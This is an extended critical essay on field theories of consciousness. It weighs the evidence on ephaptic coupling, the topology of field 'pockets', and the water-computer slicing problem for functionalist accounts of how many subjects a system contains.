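Suppose the voltage along a strip of cortex has two peaks of 100 microvolts with a dip to 40 between them. A theorist who counts each region above 50 microvolts as a pocket finds two pockets. Adding 20 microvolts everywhere leaves the electric field unchanged but raises the dip to 60, so the two pockets become one. If pockets were subjects, relabelling the voltage would merge two subjects without any physical change.

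Gómez-Emilsson makes this argument for any quantity whose absolute value has no physical effect, and concludes that a pocket can't be a level set, the set of points where a quantity takes one chosen value. The argument is correct for voltage but doesn't apply to $I_1$ and $I_2$, because adding a constant to either would describe a different physical situation. Their zero surfaces fail for the other reasons given above.

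His alternative is to use quantities that don't depend on a chosen value, such as winding numbers, which count how many times arrows turn around a defect. But a winding number belongs to a particular field, and if that is the electric or magnetic field alone, the result can again depend on the observer's frame. *Detecting reconnection sites using the Lorentz Transformations for electromagnetic fields* (2021) shows how to remove the component of the magnetic field perpendicular to the electric field at a point by moving to a suitable frame. This works only if the required speed is below that of light. A defect where the magnetic field vanishes can therefore exist for one observer and not for another.

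### The Aharonov–Bohm effect

Gómez-Emilsson's "poster child" for a quantity that avoids level sets is the Aharonov–Bohm effect, in which the magnetic flux inside a coil affects electrons that pass outside it. Electrons behave as waves, so a beam that passes on both sides of the coil makes bright and dark stripes on a screen where its two halves meet. Changing the current in the coil shifts the stripes.

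The usual explanation involves the vector potential $\mathbf{A}$, a quantity from which physicists calculate the magnetic field. The shift in phase between the two halves of the beam depends on $\mathbf{A}$ added up around a closed loop:

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{e}{\hbar}\oint \mathbf{A}\cdot d\boldsymbol{\ell} = \frac{e\Phi}{\hbar}$$

Different choices of $\mathbf{A}$ describe the same situation, so its value at a point has little physical meaning, but all the permitted choices give the same total around the loop. When the voltage is also included, the phase is the same for all observers in relative motion, which is not true of field lines.

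In classical physics, the electric and magnetic fields where a particle travels determine everything that happens to it. Dougherty (2020), in *The non-ideal theory of the Aharonov–Bohm effect*, explains that Yakir Aharonov and David Bohm asked in 1959 whether this is also true in quantum physics. In a region without holes, two potentials that give the same fields can't be told apart, so an experiment there can't settle the question. The region around a coil has a hole where the coil is, and there two potentials can give the same fields but different interference stripes.

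The philosophers Elay Shech and John Earman dispute this topological reading. Shech argues that the hole is an idealisation. Experimenters shield the magnet from the electrons, but no real shield is perfect, so the space open to a real electron has no hole. By the topological account, the effect then shouldn't occur. Earman argues that a proper explanation must describe how the electron behaves at the shield, and he objects to combining a quantum electron with a classical field.

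Dougherty replies that the region outside a magnet has a hole in the same ordinary sense as a doughnut, and that the effect doesn't need a shield. I see no reason in the dispute to doubt the effect, which experiments have confirmed.

The dispute is over how to explain it.

On either reading, the effect is a poor model for the edge of a subject. The relevant hole is in the region around the coil, and the experimenter created it by placing the coil there. No closed pocket of field surrounds the electron. The phase also varies continuously instead of in whole-number steps. As the current in the coil rises smoothly, so does the flux $\Phi$, and the stripes slide across the screen. The topology explains why the electrons' exact route doesn't matter, but it doesn't provide the yes-or-no change that a sharp edge needs. Superconducting rings do have whole-number steps, because the electrons' shared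 quantum state allows only certain values of the flux, but brain tissue doesn't superconduct.

The effect also requires a charged particle's wave to stay coherent all the way around the loop. Physicists have seen the effect in metal rings about a micrometre across, cooled to within about a degree of absolute zero. The currents in a brain consist mostly of ions moving through warm water. A potassium ion at body temperature has a typical wavelength of about 0.016 nanometres, much smaller than the ion itself, and it collides with water molecules trillions of times a second. It cannot stay coherent around a neuron, let alone around a region several centimetres across.

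Suppose, generously, that some charge did stay coherent around a loop 10 nanometres wide. With a brain field of 0.1 nanotesla, the phase shift would be

$$\Delta\varphi = \frac{e}{\hbar}\,B\,\pi r^2 \approx 10^{-11}\ \text{radians}$$

where $r$ is the loop's radius of 5 nanometres. A full shift of the stripes takes about 6.3 radians.

Gómez-Emilsson mentions aromatic rings, the closest thing to a working example in warm tissue. Aromatic rings are flat rings of atoms, found in dopamine, serotonin and many proteins, whose electrons spread around the whole ring and respond to the magnetic flux through it. But they are less than a nanometre across, and they behave the same way in liquid benzene as in tissue.

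## Whether the field and its edge affect the brain

Even if the brain's field contained closed pockets that every observer agreed on, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's proposal would also require those pockets to affect the brain. Researchers can test part of this requirement directly by applying electric fields to living tissue and recording how the neurons respond.

### Why an idle field would be a problem

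Some scholars regard the brain's field as epiphenomenal, meaning that neural activity produces it but it has no effect on that activity. Hunt and colleagues compare the field, on this view, to a steam engine's whistle, which is powered by the engine but doesn't help turn the wheels. If this view is right and experience belongs to the field, experience has no effect on the brain.

Evolution makes it hard to accept that feelings do nothing. Burns hurt and food tastes good, which fits their effects on the body. If pain makes animals pull away from fire, natural selection can explain this fit, because animals that enjoyed being burned would have died young. But if the feeling does nothing, an animal that enjoyed being burned but had the same neurons would pull away just as fast, so natural selection could not favor pain over pleasure.

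Speech raises a similar difficulty. When someone says "my tooth hurts", neurons move the tongue and lips. If the field doesn't affect neurons, the person would say the same words with a different field, or with none. What people say would then be poor evidence about what they feel, including their reports that experience is unified, which field theorists rely on.

Someone who thinks the field has no effect on the brain can reply that neurons cause both the field and speech, so the two could still match reliably, just as a locomotive's whistle and wheels both stop when the steam runs out. This explains why a particular report is accurate, but it leaves a coincidence in the laws connecting neurons to experience, because it doesn't explain why those laws pair burns with pain and not with pleasure.

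Pockett accepts this drawback and doesn't require conscious field patterns to influence neurons. McFadden can't do the same, because in CEMI theory the field's influence on neurons is what makes an action feel willed.

Field theorists often treat three different claims as one. The weakest is that electric fields affect nearby neurons. CEMI theory also requires the brain's field to act as a whole, so that information from many regions jointly influences what a person does. The topological proposal requires the field's edge to have an effect. Evidence that a field changes the firing of a cell beside an electrode supports only the weakest claim.

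### Single neurons in a weak field

In ephaptic coupling, electric fields outside neurons influence the firing of nearby neurons without synapses. A neuron is a long, thin conductor enclosed in a leaky membrane. A field along its length pushes the charge inside it towards one end, so the voltage across the membrane rises slightly at one end and falls at the other.

Hunt and MacIver (2026), in *A historical review of ephaptic field research*, credit Costas Anastassiou and colleagues with crucial evidence that such fields can coordinate the firing of individual neurons. The group, which included the neuroscientist Christof Koch, published the experiment in 2011. They used slices of cortex from young rats and blocked the synapses with drugs. One electrode near a cell produced an oscillating field, and others recorded the voltage inside and outside the cell. The fields averaged between 0.7 and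 5.9 volts per metre, which covers the range found in living cortex. (Neuroscientists usually write these as millivolts per millimetre, which is the same unit.)

A field of about 3 volts per metre changed the membrane voltage by only 0.16 millivolts. A resting cell needs a rise of about 25 millivolts to fire. If the voltage change stayed proportional to the field, the field would have to reach roughly 460 volts per metre to fire a resting cell by itself, far more than healthy cortex produces.

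The field had a clearer effect on cells that were already firing. The researchers injected a steady current into 25 cells to make them fire two to four times a second. The field didn't change how often they fired, but it changed when. To see why, suppose a cell's voltage is climbing 10 millivolts over 100 milliseconds on its way to the firing threshold. A push of 0.5 millivolts moves the next impulse forward by

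$$\Delta t = \frac{0.5\ \text{mV}}{10\ \text{mV}/100\ \text{ms}} = 5\ \text{ms}$$

The 0.16 millivolts measured at 3 volts per metre would shift an impulse by 1.6 milliseconds. This agrees with the detailed computer models that Hunt cites, in which fields of 1 to 5 volts per metre shift impulses by 1 to 3 milliseconds.

The researchers scored the effect from 0, for impulses spread evenly over the field's cycle, to 1, for impulses that all came at the same point in it. At one cycle per second, the weakest field gave a score of 0.046 and the strongest 0.145. If the chance of firing varied smoothly over the cycle, a score of 0.145 would mean cells were about 29% more likely than average to fire at the best moment and 29% less likely at the worst. The effect is real, but even at the strongest field most of the timing came from something else.

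In simultaneous recordings from four neighbouring cells, a strong enough slow field made the cells fire closer to the same point in its cycle. Because the synapses were blocked, the cells had no ordinary way of coordinating, so this is causal evidence that a shared field can coordinate them.

The effect weakened at higher frequencies. At one cycle per second, 0.7 volts per metre was enough to produce a statistically significant change, but at 30 cycles per second the threshold was about 5.6 volts per metre. This fits poorly with McFadden's link between awareness and faster synchrony, because rhythms of around one cycle per second are typical of deep sleep and anaesthesia. Later work eases the difficulty somewhat. Hunt and MacIver describe a 2024 study of rodent and human neurons in which the main excitatory cells followed both slow and fast fields, while two classes of inhibitory cell mostly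 followed fast ones.

### Groups of neurons

A network can respond to a field too weak to matter much to any one cell. Suppose a field raises the voltage of 10,000 connected cells by 0.1 millivolts each, while random noise moves each by 0.3 millivolts. If the noise is independent from cell to cell, its average over the group is only

$$\frac{0.3\ \text{mV}}{\sqrt{10{,}000}} = 0.003\ \text{mV}$$

so the group's shared shift stands out clearly. Real noise is partly shared, which makes the advantage smaller.

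Flavio Fröhlich and David McCormick tested the effect of electric fields on a whole network of neurons in *Endogenous electric fields may guide neocortical network activity* (2010). Slices of ferret cortex produce a slow oscillation by themselves, alternating between bursts of activity and silence as the cortex does in deep sleep. According to the review *Effects of weak transcranial alternating current stimulation on brain activity*, steady fields of 0.5 to 4 volts per metre sped up the rhythm by shortening the silences. Oscillating fields synchronised the bursts with the field.

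Fröhlich and McCormick also applied a field to the tissue that was computed in real time from the tissue's own activity. Fröhlich and Schmidt (2013), in *Rational design of transcranial current stimulation (TCS) through mechanistic insights*, explain that positive feedback, which imitated the natural field, made the bursts more regular, and negative feedback made them less regular. They conclude that the brain's own field causally shapes cortical rhythms.

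The experiment comes close to showing that the tissue's natural field affects its rhythm. Scientific American's *Cortical Call Out* describes the applied field as an exaggerated version of the loop the researchers were investigating. The apparatus calculated the opposing field from the neurons' firing rather than measuring the tissue's own field and cancelling it. A disruptive outside field might make the rhythm irregular even if the natural field played little part in it.

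Dominique Durand's *Neural WiFi* describes how his group at Case Western Reserve University canceled the field in brain tissue. The group first noticed that activity still spread through the tissue after they had removed the calcium that synapses need. Blocking gap junctions, the direct channels between some cells, didn't stop it either. They then built a device that sensed the local field and generated an opposing one to hold it at zero. The activity stopped spreading exactly where they applied the opposing field.

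Chiang, Durand and colleagues studied a slow rhythm of this kind in *Slow periodic activity in the longitudinal hippocampal slice can self-propagate non-synaptically* (2019). In slices of mouse hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, the waves moved at about 0.1 metres per second whether or not synapses were working. Applied fields as strong as the tissue's own, 1 to 5 volts per metre, could change or block them. The waves also crossed a complete cut through the slice if the gap was no wider than 400 micrometres.

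This is the strongest evidence that the tissue's own field can have an important effect, because the activity changed when the researchers intervened on that field. But the waves spread as each group of cells excites the next, and the field doesn't carry them to distant cells at once. Their speed reflects the time needed to recruit each group. At 0.1 metres per second, a wave covers 2.5 millimetres in 25 milliseconds and needs half a second to cross the 5 centimetres of a large pocket, which would have vanished long before then.

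Koch worked on the rat experiment but was sceptical of the hippocampal results. *Fields or firings?* quotes his doubts about their "statistical validity and effect size" and replies that too many different studies now report ephaptic effects for them all to be flukes. That is a reasonable argument that the effect exists, but it doesn't show that the effect is large.

Rebollo, Telenczuk and colleagues (2021), in *Modulation of intercolumnar synchronization by endogenous electric fields in cerebral cortex*, tested a similar idea in another laboratory and tissue. They cut slices of visual cortex in two and left the halves touching, then used puffs of the neurotransmitter glutamate to speed up or slow down the bursts in one half. In 10 of 16 slices, the rhythm of the other half changed in the same direction. The change took about 17 seconds and the two rhythms never matched exactly, so Rebollo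 and colleagues call the result loose synchronisation.

The effect depended on direction. When they turned one half upside down, so that its deep layers lay beside the other half's upper layers, the rhythm no longer followed. They tried this in only three slices, but the result makes physical sense because a field that pushes upright cells towards firing pushes inverted cells away from it.

The field that crossed the cut was very weak a millimetre or two away. The voltage was about 530 microvolts at the source, 6.7 microvolts at 1.5 millimetres and 3.5 at 3 millimetres. The average field along the slice between the last two points was about 0.002 volts per metre, less than 1/200 of the weakest steady field in the ferret experiments. The field most likely acted on cells right beside the cut, and synapses spread the effect through the rest of that half of the slice.

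In three living ferrets, *Transcranial alternating current stimulation entrains alpha oscillations* found that applied fields below 0.5 volts per metre, at a frequency common in waking brains, could draw neurons into their rhythm. This is causal evidence about external fields. Evidence about cells' own fields comes from living fruit flies, whose taste and smell neurons sit in small groups inside hollow bristles. The cells in each group share a little fluid, so a change in one cell's current alters the voltage in that fluid and affects its neighbours.

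*Asymmetric ephaptic inhibition between compartmentalized olfactory receptor neurons* tested this by joining two neighbouring bristles with a metal electrode. The electrical connection was enough for cells in one bristle to inhibit cells in the other. *An evolutionarily conserved cation channel tunes the sensitivity of gustatory neurons* (2025) then found that the HCN channel, a membrane protein, makes inhibition between taste neurons run one way. Sweet-sensing cells suppress neighbouring bitter-sensing cells, and the channel keeps the bitter-sensing cells from suppressing them in return.

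In *Computing with electromagnetic fields rather than binary digits*, McFadden points out that the human version of the channel works in the fly, and infers that communication by fields is ancient and conserved across species. But the experiment shows only that the channel is conserved. HCN channels also help set the heartbeat, so a human channel can work in a fly's taste cell without having any ephaptic role in a human brain. Results from cells sealed together in a bristle are also weak evidence about a field spread through open tissue.

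Together, these experiments establish that fields as strong as the brain's own can affect neurons, but how much they matter in a healthy human brain is much less certain. *Extracellular stimulation and ephaptic coupling of neurons*, a modelling paper from February 2026, describes a long debate on this point. Ephaptic effects should be strongest in very narrow gaps between cells, where voltages are hard to measure, so researchers have often relied on models without checking them by experiment. *Regular afferent activity and structural homogeneity gate ephaptic synchronization*, a paper from August 2026, reports a simulation of 100 spinal nerve fibres in which removing the ephaptic term weakened the fibres' synchrony. That result depends on the model's assumptions and still needs to be tested in real fibres.

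### The field as a whole

McFadden's best evidence for a larger role comes from work on memory by Dimitris Pinotsis and Earl Miller. Two monkeys saw a target in one of six directions, remembered it for 750 milliseconds and then looked towards it. Arrays of 32 electrodes recorded voltages in two areas of cortex that control eye movements. In 2022, Pinotsis and Miller reported that the electric field's pattern varied with the remembered direction and was more stable from trial to trial than the activity of the neurons.

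Pinotsis and Miller (2023), in *In vivo ephaptic coupling allows memory network formation*, reanalysed the same recordings. They compared a model in which the field feeds back on neurons with one in which it doesn't. They also used Granger causality, a statistical test of whether one signal's past helps predict a second signal beyond what the second signal's own past predicts. They concluded that the field guides the neurons in both areas.

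McFadden calls this a considerable challenge to neuronal accounts of working memory. But Pinotsis and Miller didn't change the field to see whether the monkeys' memory changed. They also calculated the field from the recorded activity rather than measuring it directly. Their model treats groups of neurons as aligned cylinders firing in step, and they acknowledge that real fields will be smaller where these assumptions fail.

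A field also adds up contributions from many cells, so it can stay steady while the cells vary, even if it has no effect on them. If 100 neurons each have an even, independent chance of being active on a given trial, any one of them is unpredictable, but the number active is usually between 45 and 55. Granger causality doesn't show that the field affects the cells either, because when two signals come from the same process, the less noisy one can help predict the other without causing it.

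Physics also limits the sense in which the field could act "as a whole." The force on a charge in a membrane depends on the field at that spot, so two brain fields that were identical at one neuron and different everywhere else would push on that neuron in the same way at that moment. Distant regions can therefore affect a neuron through the field only by contributing to the field's value at that neuron.

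Those contributions are tiny. Take a patch of cortex one centimetre across with a synchronised field of 3 volts per metre. Outside the patch, the field weakens roughly with the cube of distance from the centre:

$$E \approx 3\ \text{V/m}\times\left(\frac{0.5\ \text{cm}}{5\ \text{cm}}\right)^3 = 0.003\ \text{V/m}$$

at a distance of 5 centimetres. Going by the rat experiment, this would change a neuron's voltage by about 0.16 microvolts. The cell's own noise is more than a thousand times larger, and a typical excitatory synapse produces a change about three thousand times larger.

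McFadden stresses that opening a single ion channel may be enough to fire a cell that is already close to firing. But a cell that sensitive would respond to noise at least as readily as to the field. Averaging over more than a million cells could in principle recover the signal, if their noise were independent. Nobody has shown that the brain does this, and nerve fibres already carry signals between the same regions far more effectively.

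He also compares the field's role to that of brain–computer interfaces, which record electrical activity from a paralysed person and use it to move a prosthetic limb. These devices show that the field carries usable information about what the person intends, but they extract it with an electronic amplifier and a computer, which neurons don't have.

*Subthreshold Oscillating Waves in Neural Tissue Propagate by Volume Conduction* is a better experimental lead because CEMI theory relies on waves combining. In six hippocampal slices, waves at 5 to 50 cycles per second crossed a complete cut through the tissue, and the paper also reports that such waves interfere. But they moved at about 0.1 metres per second, so cells were passing them on. Their interference is evidence about how neurons respond when two waves arrive and doesn't show that a brain-wide field computes anything.

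Current evidence supports an influence of the brain's field that reaches a few millimetres at most without help from other cells. Patterns in the field may reflect the combined activity of large groups of neurons, and their local effects may add up, but no experiment has shown the whole field acting as a single unit.

### Metal in the cortex

Older experiments tried to disrupt the field directly. In the 1940s, the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler proposed that currents spreading through the cortex match the shapes a person sees. In 1951, Karl Lashley and colleagues tested this by placing gold pins and strips of gold foil in the visual cortex of monkeys, which should have short-circuited the currents. The monkeys' vision seemed unaffected, and Lashley's group concluded that such currents are "not an important factor in cerebral integration".

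In 1955, Roger Sperry and colleagues cut many fine slices into the visual cortex of cats and implanted tantalum wires. In related work, they inserted insulating mica plates. The cats could still distinguish patterns, most with little loss of ability. Hunt and MacIver blame Lashley's experiment for pushing field theories to the margins of neuroscience for decades.

Bruce MacIver, an anaesthesia researcher at Stanford University, replied in 2022 that the important fields point towards the centre of the brain, where conductors near the surface would barely affect them. In the 2026 review, Hunt and MacIver no longer describe the fields as pointing inward, and say instead that they permeate the whole tissue, so a disturbance at the surface couldn't remove them. This is true, but by saying so they also concede that the metal should have disturbed the field around it, and some of Lashley's pins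 went into the cortex.

There is a better reply, from the physics of metal in salt water. Electrons carry current in metal and ions carry it in the brain, so at low voltages current passes between them mainly by charging a thin layer at the metal's surface. If this layer stores about 0.2 farads per square metre, a metal object short-circuits tissue of conductivity $\sigma$ at frequency $f$ only if it is longer than roughly

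$$\ell = \frac{\sigma}{2\pi f C}$$

where $C$ is the stored charge per volt per square metre. This is about 6 millimetres at 40 cycles per second and 24 centimetres at one cycle per second. Small pins and strips would have shorted out fast rhythms only partly and slow ones hardly at all. This calculation is original and approximate, but it suggests that the gold was a much weaker test than Lashley supposed.

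Sperry's cuts have a different limitation, because they severed many of the sideways nerve connections within the cortex as well as altering the field. The cats still did well, so the result counts as much against some theories based on nerve connections as against field theories, and mostly shows how well the visual system tolerates damage.

These experiments don't refute ephaptic coupling, which researchers have since measured directly, but they are a bigger problem for theories that depend on the field's overall shape. No current crosses a sheet of mica, so the field lines bend around it, and each sheet adds a sealed surface inside the cortex. Animals can't describe their experience, but patients with epilepsy can, and some have sheets of electrodes on their cortex for days while doctors look for the source of their seizures. They converse normally, although each sheet rearranges the field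 lines around it.

### Magnets round the head

People also stay conscious in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scanners. A typical scanner has a steady field of 3 tesla, more than a billion times the brain's own magnetic field even at a generous estimate. The Faraday cage that McFadden relies on for privacy doesn't keep this field out.

CEMI theory can still explain this. Neurons respond to voltages, and a steady magnetic field pushes only on moving charges. The usual explanation for the dizziness some people feel in strong MRI scanners is that the field pushes on currents in the fluid of the inner ear.

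The scanner's changing fields are a closer test. To build an image, it switches additional magnetic fields on and off. If the field through the head changes at 20 tesla per second, the induced electric field at a radius of 7 centimetres is

$$E = \frac{r}{2}\,\frac{dB}{dt} = \frac{0.07}{2}\times 20 = 0.7\ \text{V/m}$$

This is about as strong as the weakest field that shifted the timing of the rat neurons. But the switching happens at around a thousand cycles per second, and membranes smooth out changes that fast. A theory in which the field affects experience through neurons therefore predicts little change in experience. Transcranial magnetic stimulation, which produces brief fields of around 100 volts per metre, does make neurons fire and can alter experience, as nearly every theory of consciousness would predict.

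Theories that identify a subject with the shape of the total field can't use this defence. Wherever the brain's field is weaker than the scanner's, the scanner's field determines the direction of the total field, so the zero points and the walls between pockets move each time the scanner's field switches. Yet people being scanned don't report that their experience divides or merges.

Counting only fields in the brain's own frequency range wouldn't completely exclude the scanner's signal. Many scans repeat their switching pattern ten or more times a second, which puts part of the signal in the range of brain rhythms. Researchers who record EEG inside a scanner have to subtract it from their recordings.

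### The edge

Nobody has tested whether a closed edge in the brain's field affects neurons, because nobody has found one at the scale of a person's experience. The work on ephaptic coupling does show that neurons respond to the field's strength, its frequency and its direction relative to the cell. A slightly different field produces a slightly different voltage. The field's topology can change abruptly when the field itself has hardly changed, and in that case the neurons' voltages hardly change either.

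For example, a neuron beside the flat wall between two equal current sources a millimetre apart cannot detect the wall. At the midpoint between the sources, their contributions cancel and the field is zero. Ten micrometres to either side of that point, the field is only about 8% of what one source alone would produce at the midpoint, so it affects neurons there less than almost anywhere nearby. Elsewhere on the wall, the field runs along it, with almost the same strength and direction on both sides.

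A tiny change in the field as a pocket closes might make a neuron fire if it is already near its threshold. But an equally small change that left every pocket intact would make the same neuron fire, because the effect depends on the field's value at the cell. Gómez-Emilsson cites solar eruptions as an example of topology having effects, but they release energy stored in the field, and the brain's magnetic field stores almost none.

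Gómez-Emilsson and Percy could drop the requirement that a pocket's edge affect the brain, and say that only the field inside acts while the edge determines which parts of the field belong to one subject. But then when someone says "I can see the rose and smell it at the same time," the neurons that combine signals from sight and smell would produce that sentence whether one pocket enclosed both groups of cells or an edge separated them, provided the field at each cell stayed nearly the same. The sentence would therefore not be evidence of a single pocket, and natural selection could not have favoured brains with one large pocket over brains with thousands of small ones.

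Pockett is willing to accept a field that has no effect on the brain, and if the same were accepted of the edge, it could still be the boundary of a conscious subject. But Gómez-Emilsson and Percy used evolution to argue that the boundary must have effects, so they would have to give up one of their reasons for choosing topology.

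## How many subjects the field would contain

If the brain's field contains closed pockets, their definition doesn't limit each brain to one. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy accept this. On their account, every well-bounded pocket is a subject, a brain might contain dozens or billions of them, and other pockets might be larger than a person. They therefore have to explain why a person seems to be one subject, and the same one throughout the day.

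### Mind dust and memory

Gómez-Emilsson and Percy propose that most pockets are "mind-dust", subjects that vanish almost as soon as they form and have no sense of duration. A person's pocket is just as brief. If each one lasts five milliseconds, a person goes through 200 subjects a second and more than 11 million in a 16-hour day.

Memory makes this series feel like one person. Some part of the brain, which Gómez-Emilsson and Percy don't specify, keeps traces of the last few moments, so a pocket that encloses its activity contains those traces as well as the present. The next pocket contains mostly the same traces plus something newer, so a listener can hear a held note as long even though no pocket lasts as long as the note. Long-term memories connect the pockets of a lifetime more loosely, which would explain why memory disorders and some drugs disturb people's sense of who they are.

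Other parts of the brain supply the perceptions, plans and goals in each pocket. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that the fields from these parts compete to enter the pocket that contains the memory activity, and that people experience this as competition for their attention.

The memory criterion explains why only some subjects seem to last, but it doesn't show that the others are simple. A pocket around the visual areas could contain the whole scene in front of a person, in full colour, for five milliseconds. "Dust" would be a poor description of that subject, even though it would lack memory.

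Rosenberg had already called theories that posit subjects this freely "panpsychism run wild" and complained that an explanation so promiscuous isn't illuminating. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that a thing's existing in larger numbers than expected is no reason to deny it, since people already accept enormous numbers of things they never notice. A human body has about 30 trillion cells and seven octillion atoms, and the Earth has perhaps 20 quadrillion ants, each of which may have some rudimentary consciousness.

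This is a fair answer to anyone who is only surprised by the numbers. But the extra subjects, unlike cells, can't be observed under a microscope. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy rightly call the number of pockets an empirical question, since researchers could in principle map the field. Even with a map, though, the claim that each pocket is a subject would still be an axiom. Rosenberg wanted an explanation of why animals have experiences at their own scale. A theory that puts subjects at every scale has to explain this some other way, and this one relies entirely on memory.

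### Pockets inside pockets

Memory can pick out one subject only if just one pocket encloses the memory activity. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy expect this because they assume that any piece of field activity lies in only one closed pocket at a time. They also assume that the brain doesn't send the same memory to several places, because evolution would select against such wasteful duplication.

The second assumption is doubtful. In Pinotsis and Miller's study, two separate areas of monkey cortex took part in remembering a single direction. Brains have many reasons to keep copies of the same information, including protection against damage.

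The first assumption is false for ordinary closed surfaces. In the sealed sphere around the small magnet, each field line leaves one end of the magnet, curves round and re-enters at the other end. Spinning one of these lines around the magnet's axis sweeps out a doughnut-shaped surface that no field line crosses. Every line in the sphere produces such a surface, so the sphere contains endlessly many of them, nested like the layers of an onion. A patch of field near the centre of these layers lies inside nearly all of them.

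A defender could count only surfaces where the behaviour of the lines changes. The sphere would still count, since the lines inside it return to the magnet and the lines outside it don't, but the onion layers would not. However, these surfaces can nest too. Suppose two parallel wires carry current in the same direction through a weak uniform background field. In cross-section, the lines close to each wire circle that wire alone. Farther out, the lines circle both wires, and farther still they run past without closing. Each wire therefore has its own pocket, and both pockets sit inside a larger one that also has a definite edge.

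In the brain's electric field, the outer surface of any group of neighbouring sealed cells is also sealed. A row of ten such cells therefore contains 55 sealed regions, counting every unbroken run of one or more cells, and the fifth cell lies in 30 of them.

Suppose someone is looking at a rose and smelling it. An inner pocket 3 centimetres across encloses the activity for sight and immediate memory, and an outer pocket 6 centimetres across encloses all of that and the activity for smell. The subject in each pocket sees the rose and remembers seeing it a moment ago, but only the outer one smells it. Similar pockets follow both of them, so both subjects seem to last. The memory criterion therefore cannot be used to choose between the two subjects in one head.

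If the largest pocket is the subject, the person's boundary extends to the sealed surface at the skin. A pocket around a whole choir, if one ever formed, would enclose every singer's memory and replace all the singers as subjects. If the smallest pocket is the subject, the person shrinks to whatever small region most tightly encloses the memory activity, and probably no longer experiences the rose.

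Another reply is that an inner pocket makes a hole in the outer one, so each patch of field belongs only to the innermost pocket around it. This fits Gómez-Emilsson's later definition of a pocket as a region one can cross without meeting a separation, and it makes the premise true. But in the example, the outer subject now only smells the rose and the inner subject only sees it, so neither has the combined experience that the theory was supposed to explain. Any small pocket that closed inside a person's field would also remove its contents from that person's experience.

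Gómez-Emilsson and Percy seem to have noticed part of this difficulty. They suggest that a vortex in the field might join the green of a tennis ball to its shape, but add that the vortex must not be closed in all four dimensions of space and time, or it would be a subject itself. The field inside a person's pocket must therefore be organised without any part of it ever closing off, and they give no physical reason why this should be so.

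Integrated information theory handles overlapping systems with an exclusion rule, under which only the one with the most integrated information is conscious. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy object that being the maximum makes no difference to how a system works. A group of neurons could lose its consciousness because another group came to have more integrated information, even though the first group was working just as before. Their objection also applies to a rule that chooses among nested pockets. If the rule favored the larger pocket, a smaller subject would disappear when a larger pocket closed around it, even though nothing inside the smaller one had changed.

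The 2026 essay makes the premise harder to keep. Gómez-Emilsson replaces the separate memory link with a geometric one, in which each pocket overlaps the next in time and the recent past enters the new pocket through the overlap. If the two pockets share a region of the field during the overlap, the activity there lies in both at once, which the 2023 paper ruled out. If they exist at the same time but in different places, they share nothing that could pass on a memory.

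A similar tension appears in Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's discussion of conjoined twins who seem to share some sensations. They doubt that the twins' pockets merge, because bringing two brains' activity close enough to merge would probably destroy whatever keeps the pockets closed. Even if the pockets did merge, the result might count as a new subject. They think it more likely that one brain mechanism supplies the same information to both twins, and they conclude that privacy is more a technological matter than a metaphysical one. This account of the twins is sensible, but if one mechanism can supply two pockets, it's unclear why a memory mechanism couldn't do so within a single brain.

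### A computer made of water

Gómez-Emilsson argues that pockets at least give a definite number of subjects, which functionalism doesn't. *The "Slicing Problem" for Computational Theories of Consciousness* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2022) is the source of this argument and directs it at functionalist theories that base consciousness on computation.

They describe a computer that runs on water. A stream in a pipe stands for 1 and an empty pipe for 0. In an AND gate, two pipes point at each other above a cup. If both are running, the jets collide and fall into the cup, which feeds the output pipe. If only one is running, its jet overshoots the cup and drains away. Swapping the drain and the output gives an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when exactly one input is running. Together they make a NAND gate, which outputs 1 unless both inputs are 1:

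$$\text{NAND}(a,b) = \text{XOR}\big(1,\ \text{AND}(a,b)\big)$$

NAND gates are enough to build any digital computer, so a computer could in principle be built from gates that run on water. A swimming pool would supply the water, and a valve that opens at regular intervals would serve as the clock. The machine would be huge and prone to leaks, but it is possible in principle. Suppose it runs a program that, according to some functionalist theory, produces a conscious experience.

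The gates work in two dimensions, and the depth of the channels only gives the water room. A thin, rigid sheet can therefore slide into every pipe and gate at once, at half depth and parallel to the flow. Water then runs on both sides of the sheet, and because a stream half as deep still counts as 1, each side carries out the whole computation. The two halves no longer mix or affect each other. A button inserts or removes the sheet without changing the amount of water.

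A functionalist must now say how many subjects there are. One possibility is that each running copy of the computation has its own subject, so pressing the button would turn one subject into two. Adding more sheets would create more subjects, until the streams were too thin to flow properly, and removing the sheets would merge the subjects back into one. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call this a "consciousness-multiplying exploit" because a simple operation creates rich experiences without adding any matter.

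Alternatively, identical computations might share a single subject, however many machines run them. Pressing the button then changes nothing. But suppose a pebble falls into one half and the two computations begin to differ slightly. If the smallest difference creates a second subject, the pebble allows the same exploit as the sheet. If a second subject appears only once the difference reaches some threshold, the exploit works at that threshold instead. If it appears gradually, there must be a stage with a fraction of an extra subject, and it's unclear which half contributes the fraction, since each differs equally from the other.

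This second possibility also has strange moral results. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are suffering in slightly different ways. If identical computations share one subject, making their brain states identical would reduce three sufferers to one. It might even be right to increase Carol's mild pain to match the others'.

### What functionalists can answer

The simplest reply for functionalists is to accept the duplicates. *Quantity of experience* (Bostrom, 2006) defended that view with an earlier version of the slicing case, 16 years before the water computer.

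Bostrom's first argument is moral. Copying a brain in severe pain seems to add to the pain in the world, and the existence of an exact copy far away doesn't excuse torture here. In an infinite universe, every possible brain state probably exists somewhere already, so if identical experiences counted only once, nobody could cause any additional pain.

He also argues that merging identical experiences would undermine evidence from measurements. Astronomers have measured the temperature of the radiation left over from the Big Bang at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. In an infinite universe, some astronomers get a faulty reading of 3.1. The reading of 2.7 is good evidence because far more observers get it when it is true. If identical experiences merged, each possible observation would occur only once, and counting observers would no longer favour the correct value.

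In Bostrom's version, the computer has copper wires. He imagines dividing each wire lengthwise, first with an imaginary flat surface, then with an insulating sheet in the same position, and finally by pulling the two halves far apart. An imaginary surface can't create a mind, and moving apart two halves that are already independent shouldn't either, so the second mind must appear when the insulation goes in. Before that, current would flow around a blockage in the upper half of a wire through the lower half. The insulation prevents this, so the halves can now compute different things if given different inputs.

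The water computer's sheet is thin, but it passes through every gate and pipe and removes every route by which one half could have influenced the other. Functionalists think minds depend on such causal connections, so on their view it would be odd if severing all of them changed nothing. This is a good answer to the complaint that a thin sheet can't matter so much.

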